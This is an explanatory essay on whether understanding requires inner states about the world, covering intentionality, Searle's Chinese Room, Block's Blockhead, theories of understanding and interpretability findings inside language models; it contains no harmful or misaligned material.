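# Does understanding require representing the world?

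## What does it mean for a state to be about the world?

A state is about something when it points beyond itself, as a belief about Paris points to Paris. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a term that here has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. People usually assume that someone who understands a subject has thoughts about it, so aboutness seems to be part of understanding. Whether it is depends on what aboutness consists in, and everyday examples suggest different answers.

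A thermometer in Paris reads two degrees below zero, a guidebook contains the sentence "Paris is cold in January", and a traveller who has read the guidebook believes that Paris is cold in January. All three are related to the weather in Paris, but in different ways. The thermometer's mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the air. The sentence means what it does because of how people use English words. The belief seems to be about Paris without anyone having to read it. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives a similar list (a name, a belief, the lines on a street map, and the needle of a fuel gauge) and counts every item as being about something, at least to a first approximation. Other philosophers would count the fuel gauge only with a qualification.

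### Thoughts about what does not exist

In 1874 Franz Brentano revived the medieval notion of intentionality, or aboutness, and claimed that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. He remarked in 1911 that the person thinking must exist while the object of the thought need not, and suggested calling the link between them only "quasi-relational". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed.

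Most people now assume that thoughts can be about things outside the mind. They then have to explain what a thought is about when its object doesn't exist, as with a thought about Pegasus. Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that the many accounts tracing this puzzle to Brentano's 1874 book misread it. Brentano held at the time that the object of every thought lies within the mental act itself, whether the thought is about Paris or Pegasus, so Pegasus posed no special difficulty for him.

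Dennett and Haugeland (1987) argue in *Intentionality* that a thought about Poseidon is not about the idea of Poseidon, even though the idea exists and the god does not. An atheist can agree that the idea exists without believing in the god. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and wants the diamond itself. The same applies to things that exist, since the belief that London is crowded is about the city, not anyone's idea of it. They add that it matters how a thought picks out its object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless.

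Philosophers handle such cases by distinguishing a state's content, or how it presents things as being, from its referent, the thing it picks out, if any. The name "Zeus" has a content but no referent, which may be the sense in which, for Speaks, it aims at something and misses.

A state can be about something without being about the world. A thought can concern the number 7, Sherlock Holmes or the spelling of a word. World-directed states concern things such as cities, coats and weather. The difference matters for systems that work on text. A state inside such a system might track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which makes it a candidate for being about language. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it is a further question whether any of the system's states are about the things the sentences describe.

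### Vehicles, contents and cheap mappings

In the sense that matters for most of the debate, a representation is an inner state that stands for something, guides the system accordingly, and can be wrong about it. Its vehicle is the physical state itself, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or of voltages in a chip, and its content is what that state represents.

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the pair with an adding machine. Suppose that whenever the machine goes into state p₁ and then into state p₂, this causes it to go into state p₃. Suppose also that some mapping f assigns a number to each state, so that

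f(p₃) = f(p₁) + f(p₂)

holds for every such trio. Then the machine computes addition. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents.

But Egan notes that mappings are easy to find. If we assign each state of the same machine the number g(p) = 2^f(p) instead, then g(p₃) = g(p₁) × g(p₂), and the machine multiplies. If a mapping were enough to give a state its content, the machine would be about sums, products and many other things. Most philosophers therefore look for a stronger connection between a state and what it represents, perhaps a causal or evolutionary one, but they disagree about which.

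### Why carrying information is not enough

Reliable correlation is the obvious candidate for what makes a state about the world. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed this idea in detail. Roughly, he held that a state carries information about a condition if, by a law of nature, the state would not occur unless the condition held. In this sense, smoke carries information about fire, a fingerprint about a finger, and the height of a mercury column about temperature.

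Correlation of this kind is everywhere, but it isn't enough for representation. One problem is that a state that correlates with one thing also correlates with whatever is connected to that thing by a natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a galvanometer, whose needle indicates the flow of current and therefore also a difference in voltage, since a law connects the two. But a person can believe that current is flowing without believing anything about voltage.

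The other problem with correlation is that it leaves no room for error. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age. If a drought leaves a year without a ring, a forester who counts the rings will get the age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog. Suppose that flies usually trigger a certain state in the frog's nervous system and that bees sometimes do. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee hasn't misperceived anything. Dretske himself, whom Egan quotes, held that a system that gets things right has anything close to meaning only if it can also get things wrong.

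So philosophers usually require more than information. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the system must also use the state to guide what it does, and there must be a standard by which the state can be incorrect. Many theories derive this standard from the history of selection or learning that gave the state its function. The traveller's belief easily meets these requirements. It responds to evidence about Paris, it led the traveller to pack a coat, and it would be wrong if the week turned out warm.

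Some accounts are stricter. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely to an observer. Wu also distinguishes a middle category, the statistical encoding, which is a state that compresses regularities in data, as the number patterns learned by a neural network do. Wu allows encodings to be called representations, but argues that no amount of added complexity turns an encoding into a state that the system uses for what it is about, whereas quite a simple state could qualify. Anyone who says that a machine "represents" something could mean any of these, and much disagreement comes from not saying which.

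### Borrowed aboutness

A thermometer that sticks at twenty degrees in a frost gives a wrong reading, so it seems that a thermometer can misrepresent after all. The usual explanation is that the reading counts as an error only because the thermometer's makers and users mean the column to show the temperature. Philosophers say that the thermometer has derived aboutness, as does the guidebook's sentence. A state has original aboutness if it is about something without anyone having interpreted or designed it that way, and beliefs are the standard example.

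Dennett and Haugeland show how thoroughly a machine's aboutness can depend on its setting. An American vending machine enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless slugs put it in the same state, and those cases count as mistakes. For years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the quarter, so such machines responded to both coins in the same way. If the machine is moved to Panama, it is correct when it accepts a quarter-balboa, and the American quarter counts as a slug. The machine's inner workings are the same in both countries, and only the purposes of the people around it differ.

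Thoughts do not seem to get their aboutness from a user, as photographs do. *The Many Problems of Representation*, a survey of the subject, explains that a photograph shows a party because viewers see the party in it, but nobody sits inside the head viewing the neurons. If all aboutness came from users, it would have no original source.

Dennett and Haugeland are nonetheless suspicious of the distinction between original and derived aboutness. They think the most promising approach is to treat mental states as representations but deny that their aboutness is original in any deep sense. Dennett argues that natural selection produced human minds, much as engineers produced the vending machine. Anyone who accepts this will find it harder to dismiss a machine's states because somebody built it. Defenders of the distinction can reply that an encyclopedia is full of derived aboutness but understands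 nothing.

### Competence, and the systems now in dispute

Competence is a reliable, general capacity to succeed in a domain. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe robust competence as a stable and flexible ability to succeed at certain tasks across varied situations. They treat it as a fact about behaviour and distinguish it from understanding, which is a fact about how a mind is organised.

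A single performance, good or bad, is fallible evidence of competence. A student may pass an exam by having seen the questions, and a good pianist may play badly with a cold. Millière and Buckner warn that machines can likewise pass a test because similar items appeared in their training data, or fail it for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Linguists and psychologists often use "competence" to mean the inner knowledge behind performance. That definition is unsuitable for asking whether competence requires inner representation, because it would settle the answer in advance.

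Language models make this question pressing. They are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. They then usually train it further on example answers and on human preferences among answers, and often on tasks that require reasoning and action. This further training changes the same weights, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses that it does not just add a filter to a neutral core. The weights normally stay fixed when the model is in use, but its activity varies with the text. At each layer of the network, each token has its own long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer transforms based on the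 surrounding tokens. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it. Researchers therefore have to investigate whether any of these activations are about anything.

### Two questions and three positions

Whether understanding requires states that are about the world is easily confused with whether a system can deal competently with the world without such states. A philosopher can answer either question without having answered the other, because the first is about what counts as understanding and the second is about what a system needs in order to succeed.

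On one view, any system with the right kind of competence also has states that are about the world. "The right kind" excludes the vending machine and other devices that can do only one narrow thing. Some who are drawn to this view think that no system could cope with a varied and changing world unless it had inner states that stood for parts of that world. Others, closer to Dennett, think that talk of beliefs is justified because it predicts what a system will do, and that there is no deeper fact about whether the system has them. If either group is right, whether understanding requires such states matters much less in practice, because every system competent enough to be a candidate for understanding would have them anyway.

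Suppose instead that the two can come apart. Then the question about understanding matters a great deal, and the answers to it divide people.

Those who think understanding requires states that are about the world can accept that a machine is highly competent and still deny that it understands. Queloz and Beckmann give one reason for this requirement, which is that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of it, an inner representation of how its parts fit together, and this model makes competence possible. Their account leaves open whether competence could have another source. Wu considers language models the first systems to perform at a high cognitive level without clearly having come to represent anything, but does not claim that they represent nothing. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a firmer claim about meaning, arguing that a system trained only on text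 cannot learn what words mean because its training does not include the link between words and things.

The remaining position is that competence and aboutness can each occur without the other, and that understanding requires only competence. Queloz and Beckmann, who reject this position, cite Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus for it. They report that Brandom thinks a student comes to understand mathematics by practising the moves until they are mastered, with no inner light to wait for, and that Koralus thinks competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. People who hold this position can accept that mathematicians have thoughts about numbers while denying that these thoughts are what make them understand.

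Even if understanding does not require states that are about the world, machines may still lack it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also starts from Brandom and locates meaning in the human practice of giving and assessing reasons, which produces representation among other things. It concludes that language models lack understanding, and that a richer inner model of the world would bring a machine no closer to it, because such a model is not that kind of practice.

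## Is understanding a matter of what is inside a system or of what it can do?

Suppose that two computer programs predict how far a dropped object will fall in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, stores a finite table of measured falls and reads off the distance for each time. The second, EQUATION, calculates the distance d from the time t with a formula from Newtonian physics,

d = ½gt²

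where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right. EQUATION gets only 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. Which program has the better understanding of falling objects?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues devised this example in *Machine understanding* (2026) to show that people can agree on all the facts about two systems and still disagree about which one understands. They imagine a Dr Benchmark, who thinks a high score is at least part of what understanding is and so favours LOOK-UP. A colleague, Dr Decode, thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding and favours EQUATION, because the formula captures something about how falls come about that the table leaves implicit.

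Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding is a matter of having the right inner structure. On this account EQUATION understands and LOOK-UP doesn't, because only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The verdict would be the same if the programs scored equally, as they could when tested on times that are in the table and objects that air barely slows.

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Which system this favours depends on which ability matters, though it seems to favour LOOK-UP. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION answers 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP has no answer. Chen and colleagues point out that if the ability that matters is coping with new cases, an ability-based account can favour EQUATION without anyone looking inside. AI researchers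 usually care about this ability and treat a test as a sample of a more general one.

Another question is how new the cases need to be. A program that averaged neighbouring entries in an idealised table would answer 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is close enough for many purposes. But this method would fail for a time longer than any in the table, because there would be no later entry to average.

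The example doesn't settle whether understanding requires states about the world. LOOK-UP's entries record real falls, guide its answers and can be wrong, so they are about falling, at least in the derived sense in which a thermometer reading is about temperature. EQUATION differs because it has a state about the relation between time and distance. So even for Dr Decode, having states about the target is not enough for understanding. Chen and colleagues also note that the inner structure that matters need not be representational, so not all model-based accounts require such states.

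### Adding history and experience

Chen and colleagues describe two requirements that someone could add to either account. One is that the model or ability must have come from the right source. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If it seems that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, the reason must be its history, because its present structure and abilities fit both people equally well.

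For people too, philosophers disagree about how much understanding depends on how someone acquired their beliefs. In a case from Jonathan Kvanvig, a reader's dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader could understand the history. Duncan Pritchard and others reply that nobody can come to understand the world by that kind of luck.

The other possible requirement is experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is probably means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. Experience seems most relevant to understanding people, and it doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. Chen and colleagues also suggest that it may be a cause of understanding rather than a part of it. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form an adequate model of love, but then the understanding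 consists of the model.

### Seeing how things hang together

Philosophers often begin from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, which seems to separate understanding from knowing isolated facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) discusses an example from Bradford Skow, in which a person may know that acid reddened litmus paper without understanding why the colour changed. Others think that such a person does understand, though not very much.

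"Grasping" is a metaphor, and many philosophers explain it as an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict what changing one part will do to the rest. Woodward (1997) makes the related point that a good explanation shows both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under other conditions. Such an explanation answers what he calls "what if things had been different" questions.

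EQUATION can answer some of these questions. If an object had fallen for three seconds instead of two, it would have fallen 44.1 metres instead of 19.6. If the program lets its user change g, it can also calculate that the object would have fallen 3.2 metres in two seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.6. LOOK-UP can answer the first question if its table has entries for both times, but it cannot answer the second.

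Woodward's questions are about the target, but a system could in principle answer them correctly whatever its inner states were like. Stephen Grimm, a co-author of *Machine understanding*, says more about those inner states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm compares what the mind takes up to a map whose nodes are variables. To understand the target, the mind must be able to anticipate how changing one variable would change the others. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), Grimm argues that we primarily grasp the causal relationships themselves, not propositions about them.

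John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan, for example, is normally a vehicle, and the streets are the object. Mental representations could also be vehicles, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that they are not the only ones. Perhaps a person can grasp how a device works by handling it, and form a mental map of it only later. All understanding is *of* something, but it doesn't follow that understanding is made up of inner states that each stand for some part of that thing.

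### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding requires inner representations. In *Understanding as Compression*, he argues that to understand something is to have a small "representational kernel" and be able to generate useful information from it. For example, a student who has crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite a thirty-step proof that the teacher has never memorised. The teacher understands the proof in Wilkenfeld's sense by remembering a few basic facts and rules and being able to rebuild it from them. Chen and colleagues class the account as a hybrid because it requires both a model and an ability.

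Wilkenfeld makes the idea more precise with a measure called minimum description length. If H is a hypothesis about some data D, the quantity to minimise is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of a description of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of a description of the data that makes use of it. A long string that alternates between 0 and 1 takes many symbols to write out, but the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes few. Other things being equal, a person understands something better if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

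By this measure, the formula for falling objects does better than the table if the table is long. LOOK-UP needs an entry for every time, while EQUATION needs one line, plus corrections wherever air resistance matters. For three measurements, the table might well be shorter.

How well something compresses depends on what data one wants to cover. Wilkenfeld considers 22 scattered points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial can fit them more closely, but partly by fitting random error, so it will predict new points badly. Wilkenfeld accepts the odd result that the tenth-degree polynomial gives more understanding of those 22 points alone. The quadratic is better for understanding their place in the wider world, which is usually what people want.

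Wilkenfeld offers compression as an account of understanding in people, and ties it to what they can remember and use. Someone who knows only which button starts a prediction program doesn't understand much, however good the predictions are. A rule for compressing the typography of a proof might be useful to a computer, but it wouldn't normally help a person understand the proof. Anyone applying the account to machines therefore has to decide which kinds of compression count for them.

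### Use and competence

Ludwig Wittgenstein is the main source of the opposing view. As Chen and colleagues read him, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, and this doesn't require any particular representation in the head. Wittgenstein argues for this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose that hearing the word "cube" brings a picture of a cube to mind. The picture doesn't by itself determine how to use the word, since with a suitable method of projection it could fit a triangular prism. A person shows that they understand "cube" by which things they go on to call cubes.

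Another of Wittgenstein's examples is a problem for accounts based on use. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes the series correctly up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. Up to 1000, the pupil's answers matched those of someone who understood the instruction. Any finite run of correct answers fits many ways of continuing, so attributing an ability always goes beyond the observed performance. Looking inside may not solve the problem, because a formula in the head also has to be applied. Wilkenfeld acknowledges the problem and does not claim that compression solves it.

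Daniel Dennett also starts from competence, arguing in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that comprehension is built up from competences. This reverses the common assumption that a creature does something well because it understands what it is doing. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a calculator adds without knowing what arithmetic is. People can do much more, such as try out an action in thought and discuss their reasons with others. Dennett considers these further competences, and he holds that comprehension comes in degrees as they accumulate and that nothing else is needed.

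Wittgenstein's account doesn't presuppose inner states about what is understood. Dennett's is harder to classify. Trying out an action in thought seems to need something that stands for the action and its results, so representation is part of some competences but not the source of them all. Dennett also holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it, and by that standard any serious candidate for understanding will have some beliefs about its surroundings anyway.

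### Does understanding have to be true?

Strictly speaking, EQUATION's formula is false for any object falling through air. Scientists routinely rely on such idealisations, including frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents. If these help people understand the world, it seems that understanding doesn't have to be accurate.

Catherine Elgin accepts this conclusion. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample whose colour is slightly off but which still shows a customer what jonquil yellow looks like. Angela Potochnik also accepts it, because she thinks the world is a tangle of causal patterns and that scientists who get one pattern right will misrepresent the whole.

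Defenders of a truth requirement reply that the understanding does not come from the false parts. Michael Strevens's account of the ideal gas law shows how this could be so. The law treats the long-range forces between molecules as zero. According to Strevens, this helps because it indicates that those forces make no difference to the behaviour we want to explain. EQUATION can be defended in the same way for a steel ball dropped from a table, but not for a feather, whose fall depends heavily on the air.

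The two sides may be closer than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Potochnik may want to explain the concrete behaviour of a gas in a container, while Strevens may want to explain the more abstract fact that the gas expanded. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy as one of the things that make understanding better. Understanding can then come in degrees, so an eighteenth-century chemist who thought burning wood gave off a substance called phlogiston might have had some understanding of combustion, though less than a modern chemist has.

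Without the truth requirement, understanding could still have to be about something. The ideal gas law can misrepresent gases only because it is about gases, and Elgin's slightly wrong paint sample still has to stand for jonquil yellow. A defender of a purely ability-based account could require only correct answers, but would have to say how correct they must be and on which questions. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagreed about this.

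### Three tiers in language models

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take the idea that understanding means seeing connections and apply it to what researchers have found inside language models. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, which correspond to grasping concepts, facts and principles.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which a model has when it forms a "feature", a direction in its activation space that links many appearances of one thing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge, so the feature influenced the model's behavior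 and didn't just correlate with the topic.

State-of-the-world understanding consists of connecting features in ways that reflect how the world happens to be, such as linking the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco, and keeping track of changes. The main evidence for this is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and kept an internal record of the board.

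The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces separate facts with a procedure that generates them. The best example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. The network soon got all its training examples right but failed on new ones, as LOOK-UP would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

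The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. It turned each number n into the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number, and combined the angles for a and b using standard trigonometric formulas. It then scored every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which has its maximum when c is the correct remainder. With k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. Larger values of k give sharper peaks, but more of them. By adding the scores for five values of k, the network made the correct answer stand out. During training, the researchers penalised large weights, which favoured this compact method over a memorised table.

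So the network began as something like LOOK-UP and ended as something like EQUATION. This is good evidence that training can produce a general procedure, but weaker evidence that the network's states are about anything. Its target was arithmetic, not the physical world, and although its weights carry out the rule, it isn't clear that any of its states stands for the rule. Beckmann and Queloz make a better case for representation in the lowest tier, where they argue that a feature is more than a correlate if it helps produce the model's behaviour and training has given it a function that it can fail to perform.

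### Idle models and misleading scores

The main objection to model-based accounts is that an inner model might have no effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes information that matches Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies the law. Few people would say this person understands the law. The obvious remedy is to require that the model guide behaviour, as the bridge feature does, but this makes ability part of the account.

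A model-based account also raises the question of how much an internal model must guide a system's behavior for the system to understand. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary widely in quality. In one example, researchers found a circuit, a group of components that work together, that correctly processes the form of an argument. Other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible, and they can override the circuit. A language model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument with sensible premises. The circuit had some effect on the answer but didn't reliably control it. A model-based account has to specify whether that counts as understanding validity.

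Ability-based accounts have the opposite problem, since performance is fallible evidence of competence, and worse evidence once developers train a system towards the test. Even without such training, a score doesn't settle which ability the system has. EQUATION's success with objects in a vacuum might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that even success across many tasks can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shortcuts. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92 while others work out its final digit, and together they produce 95. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell whether the model had added the numbers this way or used the method children learn at school.

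Defenders of ability-based accounts can reply that this is a problem about evidence. They never equated understanding with a test score, and if one test misleads, they can use more varied tests. They can also look inside a system to predict how it will handle new cases without treating what they find there as the understanding itself. This is a good reply as long as every relevant inner difference would eventually affect what the system does. It doesn't help with a system like Ned Block's imaginary Blockhead, which gives sensible responses in every conversation by looking them up in a vast table. Defenders then have to either accept that Blockhead understands or admit that what is inside a system matters.

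## Do the Chinese Room, Blockhead and the octopus show that competence is not enough?

Blockhead is one of several imaginary systems that hold sensible conversations but seem to understand nothing. The best known is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle devised in response to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so. It relied on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

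Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, called this kind of claim "strong AI" and tested it by imagining himself doing the computer's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and the two sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories. If a person can run the program without understanding Chinese, then running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

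### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion:

- Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols, or syntax.
- Minds have contents, or semantics.
- Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
- Therefore, running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor suffices for it.

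Few people dispute that programs are formal. Silicon chips or a man with a rulebook can run the same program, and its symbols can stand for whatever the user likes. But a computer running a program is a physical object with many properties that the program doesn't specify. Searle agrees, and he holds that brains are machines that think and that an artificial machine might think too if it had the right causal powers. His conclusion is only that nothing thinks *just because* it runs a certain program. A computer could still think for some further reason, such as the way it is connected to its surroundings.

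The premise that minds have contents is hard to give up. When someone thinks about the last presidential election, the words that go through their mind are about the election because they know what the words mean. One common objection Searle lists is that perhaps brains, too, contain only syntax, and "semantics" is a prescientific illusion. Someone who accepts this can reject his argument, but can no longer ask whether understanding requires states that are about the world, because on this view there are no such states.

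Most of the debate is about whether syntax could suffice for semantics. Searle thinks it is a logical truth that it can't. Suppose the man in the room treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone outside reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing about the symbols' shapes or order makes one reading correct. Egan's adding machine supports Searle here, because it also multiplies if we assign different numbers to its states.

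Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think Searle's argument begs the question. Classical AI research was a bet that the right syntactic processes, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce mental states. Searle denies this in a premise that, in their view, carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion. Their parody of the argument starts from James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had replied that waving a magnet in a dark room produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. The critic would have been wrong, because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for the eye to detect the waves. Perhaps the Chinese Room is likewise too strange and slow for us to recognise understanding in it.

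Searle replies that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while 0s and 1s, considered only as symbols, can do nothing except bring about the program's next step. If the Churchlands appeal instead to the machine's physics, they abandon strong AI, which holds that the physics is irrelevant.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the program alone matters. It is weaker against the Churchlands' description of classical AI, which includes connections to inputs and outputs. If a symbol appears in a machine whenever its camera faces a dog, we can't so easily decide that the symbol stands for a chess move. Searle's example shows that form alone doesn't settle what a symbol is about, but it leaves open whether form and causal connections together do.

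### Is the man the right place to look?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the notes and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The man can't answer a single Chinese question without the book, so the competence belongs to the whole system too. We may therefore learn as little from his ignorance as from the ignorance of one neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

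Searle responds to the systems reply by letting the man memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle also finds it absurd that a person together with "bits of paper" could understand what the person doesn't. A letter in The New York Review of Books complained that this remark misses the point of the reply.

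The computer scientist John McCarthy answered the memorising case in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions. Computers often run one program inside another, and a description of the outer program may be false of the inner one. The system is part of the man, but that doesn't mean it understands only what he understands. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a man's heart weighs about 300 grams but the man weighs far more.

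Searle has a better response to this version. The part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. The only reason to say the Chinese part understands is that its answers are good, but the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. Searle adds that we could also describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

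David Cole challenges Searle's intuition with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious of its own work. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. The man in the room may be no better placed to judge the system he belongs to. The example weakens Searle's evidence that the system lacks understanding, but it gives no positive reason to think it has any.

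### The robot reply

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols depend on the surroundings and affect them. Searle first points out that this reply concedes that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just follows the rules. He concludes that the robot has no states that are about anything.

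Defenders of the robot reply can accept the concession, because they need not believe in strong AI. They can also reject the conclusion, because it again depends on what the man knows. Nobody thinks that a cell in the visual system has to know that its signals come from the eye. If causal connections or a history of learning can make a state be about something, they could do so even if no component knows about them. Whether the robot has states about hamburgers then depends on the correct theory of content, which Searle's example doesn't supply.

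Searle makes similar arguments about more brain-like machines. If a program simulated every synapse of a Chinese speaker's brain, the man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. For neural networks, Searle imagines a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one or more nodes. Since a single worker could do the same computation step by step, he thinks the argument applies equally to networks, which would include language models.

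Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a human, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute aboutness to it. But he would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He thinks brains produce aboutness through their biological causal powers, and that whether anything else has equivalent powers is an empirical question. He doesn't identify these powers, so we can't use his view to check whether a given machine has them.

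### What Blockhead refutes

Searle intends his argument to apply to any program. Ned Block describes one particular program, and the objection to it is that it does so little.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues against a definition of intelligence that improves on the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed replies from a person's. Because a gullible or prejudiced judge can get the result wrong, the definition instead equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" Block means thought or reason, not cleverness.

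A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and it continues this way for the hour. The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

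Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once we know this, we stop taking the moves as evidence of Jones's ability. The machine similarly relies on its programmers' intelligence, but Block says it would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because all it does is look things up.

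If Block is right, no purely behavioural test can define intelligence, even one that covers everything a system *would* say. He argues that including bodily behaviour in the test would not change this, because senses with finite resolution can receive only finitely many input sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each.

The example doesn't tell us what kind of processing intelligence needs. Block says the machine lacks "richness" but admits he can't say much more about what this is. He allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He also disagrees with Searle about symbol manipulation. He thinks some systems in which little people shuffle symbols would be intelligent, and that this depends on whether the causal relations among a system's states mirror those among ours.

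### Size and compression

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition was supposed to tell us what intelligence *is*, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

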